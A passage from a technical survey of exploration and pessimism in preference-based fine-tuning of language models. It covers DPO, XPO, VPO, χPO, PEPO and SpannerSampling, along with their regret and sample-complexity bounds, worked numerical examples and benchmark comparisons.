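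For each prompt, the language model generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The learner queries the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across 100 trained heads. Thompson sampling would instead pick one head at random and show the answer that head scores highest. The learner's rule is closer to PbOP's search for the widest pair, with the heads in place of the confidence set.

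With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional offline pipeline trained on 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, the reported savings for earlier active-exploration methods for language models were two- to fivefold. The tenfold saving comes from updating the model during data collection and using uncertainty to choose pairs, neither of which the offline pipeline does. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each.

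The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose winners according to the Bradley–Terry formula and also judged the final answers. The test therefore excludes cyclic preferences and does not show how well the method works with inconsistent human annotators. The heads capture uncertainty only in the last layers of the reward model, and Asghari and colleagues list capturing it deeper in the network as future work.

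They also project that a million labels would match a billion labels in the offline pipeline, a thousandfold saving. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used, so it is much less certain than the measured tenfold saving.

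## Putting the exploration bonus into the training loss

Ensembles add extra networks to a training run, and samplers add extra noise. A developer would need neither if optimism could be written as one more term in the loss. But an optimistic learner has to know how well the best policy would do under each candidate reward function, and finding that policy normally means solving a planning problem. RLHF's KL penalty removes this obstacle because, with the penalty, the best policy has a formula.

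### A policy that contains a reward function

For a single prompt, let the learner maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref. (In this section β is the weight of the penalty, not the size of a confidence set.) The best policy for a reward function r is

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

To see why, substitute π_r into the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r), and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at π_r, and its value is V = β log Z. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r gives the reward–policy identity:

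r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + V.

Suppose the starting model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 45%, 45% and 10%, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 72%, 26% and 2%. Its log-ratios to the starting model are 0.46, −0.54 and −1.54, and adding V = 1.54 to each recovers the rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in 2023 to build direct preference optimization (DPO). They put the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of rewards. V is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

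L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

Minimizing this loss fits a policy and a reward function together, without a separate reward model or an RL solver. A language model can compute the probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so evaluating the loss takes little compute.

Online DPO alternates between fitting the policy and collecting new comparisons, with both responses drawn from the current policy. It has no mechanism for exploring responses that the policy rarely produces. For example, say there are only two possible responses, and the starting model produces the better one once in a million draws. If the better response's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.01, the best policy multiplies that response's odds by e^50 and produces it almost always. But online DPO has an 82% chance of never drawing it in 100,000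 rounds, and comparing the other response with itself provides no information for updating the policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can happen. In their two-response example, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 but only about 32 for β = 0.03, so the example matters mainly when the penalty is weak.

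### XPO: one extra term

Their algorithm, XPO, differs from online DPO in two ways:

1. For each prompt, it draws one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the starting model. A person or a model picks the better one.
2. It fits the next policy by minimizing L(π) + α·Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over all past draws from the starting model and α sets the strength of the optimism.

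The new term lowers the probability of responses that the starting model already produces. This is a form of optimism because the identity can be rearranged to V = r(ỹ) − β log(π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)). For a given reward of ỹ, a lower log π(ỹ) means a higher V, so the term favours reward functions under which the best policy would improve most on the starting model.

In the earlier example of pessimism, the data compared only A with B, and C's reward could be 0 or 4. With the same starting model and β = 1, the two reward functions lead to these policies:

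| C's reward | A | B | C | Average log π(ỹ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 26% | 2% | −1.14 |
| 4 | 33% | 12% | 55% | −1.50 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies, because both put A's reward one unit above B's. XPO's term breaks the tie in favour of the second policy, which produces C more than half the time.

The proof splits the fitted policy's shortfall into two parts. The new term controls the first, which is how far the policy's implied V falls below the true optimum. The second is the error of the implied reward on the responses the policy now generates. Coverability, the environment property that Chen, Jia and colleagues used, limits how often this error can be large on new responses while remaining small on all past ones.

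For linear softmax policies, which are the policies π_r for rewards linear in d features, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best penalized objective. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives this figure and contrasts it with online DPO, whose data requirement can grow in proportion to coverage, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. With ten features and ε = 0.1, XPO would need on the order of 10,000 comparisons. However, the d²/ε² figure omits a factor of e^(4R) implied by the general theorem of Xie and colleagues, where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 3,000 for R = 2 and 2 × 10^17 for R = 10.

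The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best penalized policy and that the environment is deterministic after the prompt. Text generation satisfies the second assumption. With random transitions, the identity no longer holds for each trajectory, and Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO loss is suitable in that setting.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive nearly the same loss in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), starting from a reward function. VPO fits the reward by likelihood and adds a bonus proportional to V. Adding a constant to the reward would inflate V, so they require the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero. Averaging the identity over that policy then gives V = −β·E_cal[log(π/π_ref)]. If the calibration policy is the starting model, this is the same as XPO's term, apart from constants.

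The guarantees for VPO and XPO differ more than their losses do. VPO's regret bound covers only linear rewards and contains the factor e^(2C + C/β), where C bounds the length of the weight vector. For C = 1, this factor is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10^44 at β = 0.01. XPO's bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β. This may be partly because XPO also samples from the starting model. Xie and colleagues report that XPO can fail to explore enough when β is small if both responses are drawn from the current policy, as they are in VPO.

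### Pessimism with the opposite sign

With a fixed dataset, the learner should prefer the first policy in the table, and reversing the sign of the bonus achieves this. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the resulting loss from a worst-case problem. They look for the policy π that does best against the least favourable reward function r:

max over π of min over r of { η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

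L(r) is the average log-loss on the comparisons, so the adversary pays for choosing a reward function that fits badly. This replaces the hard boundary of a confidence set. The baseline policy serves the same purpose as FREEHAND's reference distribution. If the maximum and the minimum can trade places, the inner problem is to find the best policy for a known r, whose value is V. The identity then turns the whole expression into

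DPO loss + ηβ·E_base[−log π(y)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to imitate given texts. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as these texts.

A dataset with one comparison shows why DPO needs the extra term. Suppose A beat B once and C never appeared. The DPO loss is lowest when B has probability zero, however the rest is divided between A and C. A policy that produces C half the time and never produces B therefore minimizes the loss, even if C is the worst response. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because β in the DPO loss only scales the log-ratios of A and B and does not constrain the probability of C. Researchers call the general problem over-optimization, where the policy drifts towards responses whose high implied reward comes from a lack of data. In this example, training the policy to imitate A removes the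 ambiguity.

Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a condition on the reward class, which holds if the class is convex. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy it. The functions that a fixed neural network architecture can represent generally do not, because the average of two such functions may need a larger network. For a language model, the theorem therefore does not show that minimizing the loss with the SFT term solves the worst-case problem, though the term is still a well-motivated heuristic.

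The shortfall bound of Liu and colleagues also grows with the square of FREEHAND's coverage coefficient, while FREEHAND's own bound grows linearly with it. If the coefficient is 10, the trainable loss may need 100 times as many comparisons as FREEHAND to guarantee the same shortfall. VPO's offline bound is weaker in another way because it depends on how well the data cover the policy the algorithm returns, which a developer cannot know in advance.

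*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) changes the penalty instead. It shows that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimization and adds a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Suppose a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one half. Under KL, this requires a reward advantage of about 13β over a response whose probability stays the same. Under the new penalty, it requires about 500,000β. With β = 0.1, a reward error of 1.3 is enough to cause this increase under KL, compared with 50,000 under the new penalty.

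The guarantee for χPO does not require a convex class, and it depends only on how well the data cover the policy the learner wants to match. But it assumes the starting model generated the responses in the dataset. Many developers train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot compute.

### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this case with an ensemble. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

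1. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using small add-on weights for a shared language model.
2. Each policy minimizes a DPO loss that draws cautious conclusions from few comparisons. In the theory, the correction amounts to adding two imaginary losses to a response's record. Three wins out of four then imply a reward difference of 0 instead of 1.1, while 30 out of 40 imply 0.92.
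3. To answer a prompt, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy in the ensemble assigns it, after a correction for scale.

If two policies give A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30%, 10% and 50%, 10%, 40%, the minimums are 50%, 10% and 10%. Leaving out the scale correction, the combined policy divides these by their total and produces C 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a simple average. PEPO can avoid adding up the minimums over all possible texts by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. When the policies disagree, it rejects more draws and answers more slowly.

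The theorem covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 prompts with 16 possible responses each and a tolerance of 0.1, these factors alone come to about 26 million. The theorem also requires a larger ensemble than the experiments used. At 95% confidence, even one prompt with three responses requires 19 policies, while Barla and colleagues trained two or three.

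They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4, and measured how often each method's answers beat those of its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

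The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, but they reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. Each figure also comes from the method's best epoch. PEPO used a faster approximation that takes the minimum token by token, which the theorem does not cover. With plain DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate levelled off. PEPO's main practical drawback is that it produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so a developer cannot train the result further.

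### The exact minimizer and the loss that people run

The theorems for XPO and VPO assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. For linear softmax policies, the DPO part is easy to minimize. Because log Z cancels, the implied reward difference between two responses is linear in the weights θ, and the fit is ordinary logistic regression. XPO's exploration term contains the log-probability of a single response, where log Z does not cancel. Since log Z is convex in θ and enters the loss with a minus sign, the total loss can have many local minima. The SFT term has the opposite sign and keeps the loss convex. The same asymmetry appeared in the search over an ellipsoid, where pessimism was easy to compute and optimism was NP-hard.

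XPO's loss can have a second minimum even when there are only two responses. Suppose users compared A with B ten times and split evenly, and five of the ten draws from the starting model were A. Plain DPO has one minimum, at a reward difference of zero. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, XPO's loss has a local peak at zero and two equally deep minima, at 1.1 and −1.1. The policy almost always shows A at one minimum and B at the other. Either works for optimistic exploration, since further comparisons will correct it.

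With the 30 yes-or-no decisions, the loss can have 2^30 such minima. They are equally deep if every past comparison changed only one decision, but if comparisons changed several at once, some minima are deeper than others. Gradient descent may then stop in a shallow one, where the regret bound does not apply.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge the non-convexity and expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks. As β approaches zero, with a suitable α, their loss approaches the standard optimistic objective. The loss is convex when β is larger than about R, but then the policy must stay close to the starting model and has little room to explore. According to Foster and colleagues, there is no known polynomial-time method for minimizing XPO's loss, even for linear softmax policies with few possible responses. They also prove that data-efficient training-time methods like XPO cannot always run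 in polynomial time. XPO's advantage is therefore practical, since its loss is differentiable and developers can at least try to minimize it with their existing tools.

Two methods from 2026 bring back an explicit measure of uncertainty. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend the identity to a broad family of penalties, each defined by a convex function f. The log-ratio becomes f′(π/π_ref), where f′ is the derivative of f. The theorem covers χPO's mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties but not a pure chi-squared penalty. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order log T for the penalized objective, but its bonus is the width of a confidence set, which they concede takes a lot of computation to find in every round. They therefore propose a second algorithm with no explicit bonus. It chooses responses according to how sensitive the best policy is to errors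 in those responses' rewards, and its shortfall is of order 1/T.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes its measure of uncertainty from linear bandits. Its method, DEPO, describes each pair of responses by 512 numbers computed from the language model's last layer. It calculates APO's norm, √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), from the pair's feature difference ψ and uses this norm as a confidence radius in the bonus.

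The paper gives a special regret bound of order √(dT/γ) for diverse data, where γ is the least that a new comparison is expected to add to the information matrix V in any direction. It also assumes that ψ has length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d. The special bound is therefore at least d√T, and it improves on the general bound by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

The loss in DEPO's experiments also differs from the one in its theorem. It evaluates the bonus on stored pairs instead of fresh responses, and it rescales the radius to about 0.02 for a typical pair. The radius only shifts the input of a sigmoid, and a shift of 0.02 changes a pair's weight in the gradient by at most 2%. The experiments can therefore show that the bonus as a whole helps, but they give little evidence that the uncertainty estimate is responsible.

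### Gains with language models

In 2024, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model choosing the preferred responses. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while DPO run the same way scored 27.3% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can move such results by three to four points. Using Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, Cen and colleagues found almost no difference between VPO and DPO, whose best AlpacaEval 2 scores over three rounds were 22.5% and 22.2%.

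The DEPO experiments are more recent and compare several bonuses under the same conditions, again over three rounds. They include POPO, a 2025 method whose bonus uses preference probabilities instead of rewards. The first three rows use Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a reward model as the judge. The last three use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with preferences based on how many tests each program passes. All figures are percentages:

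| Test | Starting model | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

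On AlpacaEval 2, DPO without any bonus gains 26 points over the starting model, and DEPO gains 31. DEPO's five-point lead over DPO and XPO's two-point lead are both well outside the reported error of about 0.6. On the two knowledge and reasoning tests, the bonuses add about one point at most. The gains over DPO on easy and medium coding problems are larger, at four to five points, but the paper reports no error for them.

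These results do not settle whether XPO's draws from the starting model help in practice. All four methods sampled responses in the same way, by default drawing both from the current policy, so XPO probably ran without the sampling rule that its theorem requires. When the DEPO experiments paired a response from the previous round's policy with one from the starting model, the final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 92.5% to 91.7%, and the average reward fell from 0.21 to −2.63. The likely reason is that an improved model beats its starting point too easily, which was also a problem with P2R's fixed reference.

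## How much the starting model matters for tractable exploration

Every method in the previous section finds new responses by sampling from a language model. If the model produces a good response once in a million draws, a learner may need about a million draws to see one, however carefully it chooses which comparisons to request. Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, clever exploration cannot reduce this number by much. Other researchers argue that ordinary training with a KL penalty explores enough without a special mechanism. These results are compatible because both allow the resources required to grow exponentially with R/β, where R is the range of the rewards and β is again the weight of the penalty. They don't establish how large this requirement is for real models.

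### Counting draws as well as labels

Foster and colleagues count labels and draws separately. A label is a numerical score for one response, and a draw is one response that a model generates. The learner works with linear softmax policies and can access text only through a sampling oracle. The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns a response from the starting model, along with that response's features. The strong oracle also lets the learner choose weights θ and receive a response from the policy π_θ. The learner sees a response's features only when an oracle returns that response, so it cannot search the space of all texts directly. Every draw takes time, so a lower bound on draws is also a lower bound on running time, without assuming P ≠ NP.

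The coverage coefficient compares the best penalized policy π* with the starting model π_ref:

C_cov = max over prompts and responses of π*(y)/π_ref(y).

A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the previous section's example, the best policy raised the probability of response A from 45% to 72%, so the coefficient is 1.6. For rewards between 0 and R, the coefficient never exceeds e^(R/β), because the ratio equals e^(r(y)/β)/Z and Z is at least 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is e^10, or about 22,000.

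Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0:

| Starting probability of the good response | β | C_cov | Its probability under the best policy | Gain in the penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.6% | 0.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 6,900 | 69% | 0.12 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 21,600 | 2% | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 998,000 | 99.8% | 0.31 |

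In the third row, a learner that never finds the good response falls only 0.002 short of the optimum, because the penalty cancels nearly all the benefit of producing it. The ceiling therefore makes the problem easier only by lowering the target. A developer who wants the one-in-a-million response has to reduce β, which raises the coefficient to nearly a million.

### One hidden response

XPO needs few labels for these policies even when coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that uses few labels needs a number of draws of order

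min{C_cov, e^(R/β)},

even with the strong oracle.

The proof uses a single prompt with Y possible responses. The starting model almost always gives a worthless null response. It gives one hidden response y* with a small probability p, and never produces any of the others. The features of y* are an unknown vector θ* of length 1, and all other responses have features of zero. Only y* earns a reward. The learner has three ways to find it:

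- It can buy labels for responses it has not seen, which takes at least about Y/8 labels.
- It can draw from the starting model, which takes about 1/p draws.
- It can guess weights θ and draw from π_θ, which multiplies the odds of y* by e^(θᵀθ*/β). To raise the odds by more than a factor of e, θᵀθ* has to exceed β, and a random direction in d dimensions achieves this with probability at most e^(−β²d/2).

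Once y* appears, the problem is solved, because its features are θ*. The example is therefore hard only in draws.

The formal theorem is weaker than the headline claim. For R = 1, it gives a bound of order min{C_cov, e^(1/(2β))} if there are at least 1/β³ features. At β = 0.1, this requires at least 1,000 features and gives a bound of about 148, rather than the headline's 22,000. The bound still grows exponentially in 1/β, reaching about 22,000 at β = 0.05 with 8,000 features.

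The theorem also assumes that the oracle returns only features, whereas a real language model gives the log-probability of each response. In the construction, exact log-probabilities would reveal θ*, because the null response becomes less likely under π_θ as θ turns towards θ*. Foster and colleagues leave this richer access to future work. The bound also does not apply to a developer who adds solutions written by people or by a stronger model, which in effect changes the starting model.

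### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose draws grow in proportion to C_cov while its labels do not depend on C_cov at all. It needs only the weak oracle:

1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the starting model. For each pair's feature difference z it computes APO's norm, √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ accumulates the pairs it has already labelled.
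2. When a pair's norm exceeds a threshold ν, it buys labels for both responses, updates Σ and moves on to the next prompt.
3. After enough prompts, it fits θ to all the labels by least squares. For a new prompt, it draws a reference response y′ from the starting model and estimates how much better each candidate y is than y′. If the norm of a pair is above ν, it sets the estimate to zero.
4. It generates candidates from the starting model and accepts each one with a probability proportional to e^(estimate/β). The accepted response follows the policy that the estimates define.
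5. It buys labels for the accepted response and y′, refits θ, and repeats from step 3 with the next prompt. At the end, it returns one of the policies from these rounds at random.

The first phase uses few labels because each one covers a poorly known direction, and with d features there can be only a limited number of these. Drawing more pairs per prompt makes the labelled pairs more likely to cover the responses the best policy would use, and requires no extra labels.

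Setting uncertain estimates to zero limits the number of draws. Without this step, an error in θ could favour responses far rarer than those the best policy produces, and step 4 would reject almost every draw. The threshold ν is small enough that the error on any remaining pair is at most β, which changes e^(estimate/β) by at most a factor of e. Getting one accepted response therefore takes on the order of C_cov draws.

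Leaving out logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

labels: R²d²/(β·min{ε, β}), draws: C_cov·(R²/β²)·(labels)².

With ten features, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels and 10^10 × C_cov draws. The lower bound is of order C_cov, so the algorithm matches it only in how the number of draws grows with C_cov. The final policy also needs on the order of C_cov draws for each answer. With C_cov = 1,000 and 10,000 rounds of exploration, the constants in the pseudocode require about 2.5 million draws per answer just to estimate the normalizing constant. The algorithm also needs C_cov, or an upper bound on it, as an input.

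### Why a better training loss is not enough

Online DPO and XPO request labels only for responses drawn from policies in the trained class, an approach Foster and colleagues call proper exploration. For R = 1, SpannerSampling keeps its number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and its running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β) and 1/ε. Foster and colleagues prove that no proper method can always achieve both in this setting, assuming that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability problems.

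In the proof, each response stands for a clause of a logical formula, and θ* encodes an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A policy π_θ almost always produces an uninformative null response unless θ itself satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper learner must therefore come close to finding the best assignment before it receives a useful label. SpannerSampling can instead draw from the starting model, discard the null responses, and request labels only for the informative ones.

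The theorem applies whatever loss the learner uses, because it restricts only which responses the learner labels. It doesn't cover learners that generate more responses than they label, such as Asghari and colleagues' learner, which generates 16 answers and picks the most uncertain pair. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so XPO may still work well on ordinary preferences.

### Exploring token by token

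Coverage of whole responses can be very poor even when coverage of each token is good, because the ratios at each position multiply, as they did for the trajectories in FREEHAND's data.

Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of draws polynomial in the largest ratio for any single token. It works backwards from the last position, fitting a policy for each position and collecting unfinished texts whose continuations would be informative. It must be able to restart from any unfinished text, which is easy with a language model. An action can also be a longer piece of text than a token, such as one lemma in a proof.

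The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that the best penalized policy is itself a linear softmax at every position. Linear rewards for the whole text do not guarantee this. In effect, the features of an unfinished text must predict how well it can end. A 30-character password that earns a reward only when complete would violate this assumption unless the features distinguished correct beginnings from incorrect ones. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and its polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

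### From scores to comparisons

All of these results use numerical scores. To learn from comparisons, SpannerSampling replaces its least-squares fit with the Bradley–Terry log-loss and otherwise stays the same. The number of labels it needs then grows by a factor of e^R, which is about 2.7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

The hidden-response bound applies without loss to learners that receive only comparisons, because, as with Kane and colleagues' hardness results, a learner that receives scores can simulate comparisons. Here the scores contain no noise, so the simulation follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

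### The case for greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues study a learner with no exploration mechanism. In each round, it fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, computes the best penalized policy for that function, and compares one response from this policy with one from the starting model. The method is greedy because it treats the current fit as correct, but it still samples responses randomly from the policy.

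The KL penalty helps this learner in two ways. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy it might need gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its starting probability, so responses from the starting model provide some information about all of these policies. The penalized objective is also flat near its maximum, so an error of w in the fitted rewards causes a loss on the order of w²/β instead of w. Since errors shrink roughly like 1/√t, the losses shrink like 1/t, and their sum grows like log T instead of √T.

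The resulting regret bound is of order e^(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ), where d is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate functions. The table shows what this means for d = 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, with hidden constants set to one:

| β | e^(1/β) | Rounds before the bound falls below an average of 1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 630 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | about 7 million |
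| 0.05 | 485 million | about 200 billion |

A regret of 1 per round is no better than learning nothing. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the exponential factor as e^(2/β)/β, which is 4.9 billion at β = 0.1.

The reward range R matters just as much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. A 99.3% win rate requires a range of 5, which makes e^(R/β) about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.1. A general preference function avoids large ranges because its values are probabilities between 0 and 1, but the theorem for fixed datasets in that setting contains a factor of e^(8/β).

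Optimism removes the exponential factor from the number of labels. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of order d·log(NT)/β for scores. In the example with β = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 per round after about 2,500 rounds instead of 7 million. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on f-divergences, obtain the same dependence on β for comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1. Both methods need the width of a confidence set in every round, and Foster and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues' algorithm is not computationally efficient in the sampling framework.

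The hidden-response construction implies that greedy sampling does need an exponential factor in the worst case, a question raised by Wu and colleagues. A greedy learner draws two responses per comparison, so if it needs on the order of e^(1/(2β)) draws to find y*, it needs comparisons of the same order. Until it finds y*, it loses about 0.5 per round. SpannerSampling avoids needing exponentially many labels by drawing many more responses than it labels.

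### Where greedy sampling is enough

Later work narrows the conditions under which greedy sampling works well. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds that a sufficiently strong penalty keeps the policy random enough to explore and proves regret bounds that do not depend on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on fewer responses, and deliberate exploration has the better guarantee.

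Even logarithmic regret depends on a strong KL penalty. For K unrelated actions over T rounds, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves a regret bound of order K(log T)²/β when the penalty strength β is large and √(KT log T) when it is small. A matching lower bound shows that √T growth is unavoidable when the penalty is weak. With 16 actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic bound is smaller only when β is above about 0.2, ignoring constants.

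*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces e^(1/β) with 1/β for greedy sampling. The result allows cyclic preferences and covers many penalties besides KL. However, it assumes that the features of the available responses cover every direction. The hidden-response construction violates this assumption because all its features lie along one line. The logarithmic bound also contains a factor of d⁴.

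Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that developers often need only the single best response, not the whole penalized policy. If every reward function in the class separates its best response from the rest by a fixed margin, the total regret of greedy sampling stays bounded however long it runs, where regret is measured by the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. The bound contains a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the starting model's average. For a reward range of 1, B is at least 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the factor is at least 2 × 10^17. A developer still has to find the top-ranked text, which may take many draws if the starting model rarely produces it.

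The simulations in these papers do not test rare responses, and both sides would predict their results. Kang used six responses and a uniform starting model, so the coverage coefficient was at most 6, and regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. Wu and colleagues also used six responses, with β = 1, so the coefficient could not exceed 2.7. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism there.

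### What to measure in real models

The total probability p that a starting model gives to good responses, measured separately for each prompt, would determine how much the model matters for tractable exploration. If each response is either right or wrong, the coverage coefficient is at most 1/p, and it is close to 1/p when β is small.

The log-probability of one correct answer can greatly understate p, the probability that the model produces any correct answer. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10^−30, but the model may express the same answer in many other ways. Repeated sampling with an automatic check estimates p directly. If 100,000 draws contain no success, p is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

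Foster and colleagues cite several 2024 studies that found favourable coverage on standard tasks. Those studies support greedy sampling for such tasks, but researchers would need to repeat the measurements with current models and on problems that a model does not already solve within a few hundred attempts. If p is above about 1 in 100, an ordinary learner soon finds good responses by chance. If p is between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, generating many responses and labelling few could save much human work. It would save little where a program checks the answers, because labelling a response is then about as easy as generating one. If p is much smaller, the developer probably needs a better starting model.

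Researchers should also measure how accurate the reward model is on the rare good responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed reward model and can sample from the starting model without limit. Its average-case coefficient C is the mean of the ratio π*/π_ref over the target policy's responses. In the worst case, any method loses at least ¼·√C·e, where e is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's responses. If C is 10,000 and e is 0.01, the worst-case loss is at least 0.25, however many responses the learner draws.

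Another experiment could test whether token-level exploration would help. Researchers could cut off correct solutions to problems with very small p at different points and have the starting model complete each one many times. If the success rate rises steadily as the model is given more of the solution, partial solutions contain information that a learner like MTSS might use. If it stays near zero until only the last few tokens are missing, the problem is closer to guessing a password, where a partly correct guess gives no sign of progress.

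## Whether gradient-trained reward networks meet the oracle assumptions

A starting model that often produces good responses helps little if the reward model misjudges them. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the learner has an oracle of a stated accuracy. In practice, the oracle is a neural network trained on the comparisons by gradient descent. Whether such a network is accurate enough is an empirical question that researchers have only partly answered.

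### What the theorems require

MinMaxDB and SquareCB need an oracle with small total squared error on a sequence of examples that depends on their own choices. As *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* points out, the oracle predicts a value for every action, but its guarantee covers only the action the learner takes. FALCON and OE2D need small expected error on new examples from the same distribution as the training batch. RPO, greedy sampling and XPO need the function that best fits the past comparisons, or one very close to it.

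"Very close" is stricter than it sounds. If two responses are evenly matched and a network gives one of them a 55% chance, its expected log-loss is 0.698 instead of 0.693. That gap of 0.005 would be hard to notice on a training curve, but over 20,000 such comparisons it adds up to 100, while the slack β for a million candidate functions was 16.8. A confidence set built around this imperfect fit is as large as one with a slack of about 117 around the true optimum. The tolerable gap per comparison also shrinks as data accumulate, since β hardly grows.

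For a large network, the exact optimum may not be desirable. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to N = 2^(16 billion) functions, so log N is about 11 billion. After n = 1 million comparisons, the usual bound on squared error, (log N)/n, is about 11,000, but the squared error of a probability cannot exceed 1. A network that large can usually assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every observed verdict, including flukes, so developers stop training early. If the resulting network predicts well, it is because of how gradient training behaves, which these theorems do not describe.

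Some bounds also depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves sublinear regret for a simulated robot that favours uncertain plans. The proof assumes that well-calibrated Gaussian processes, statistical models with a formula for their own uncertainty, describe the rewards and dynamics. The experiments use ensembles of neural networks instead, so the theorem does not cover the system tested.

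### How prediction error enters the bound

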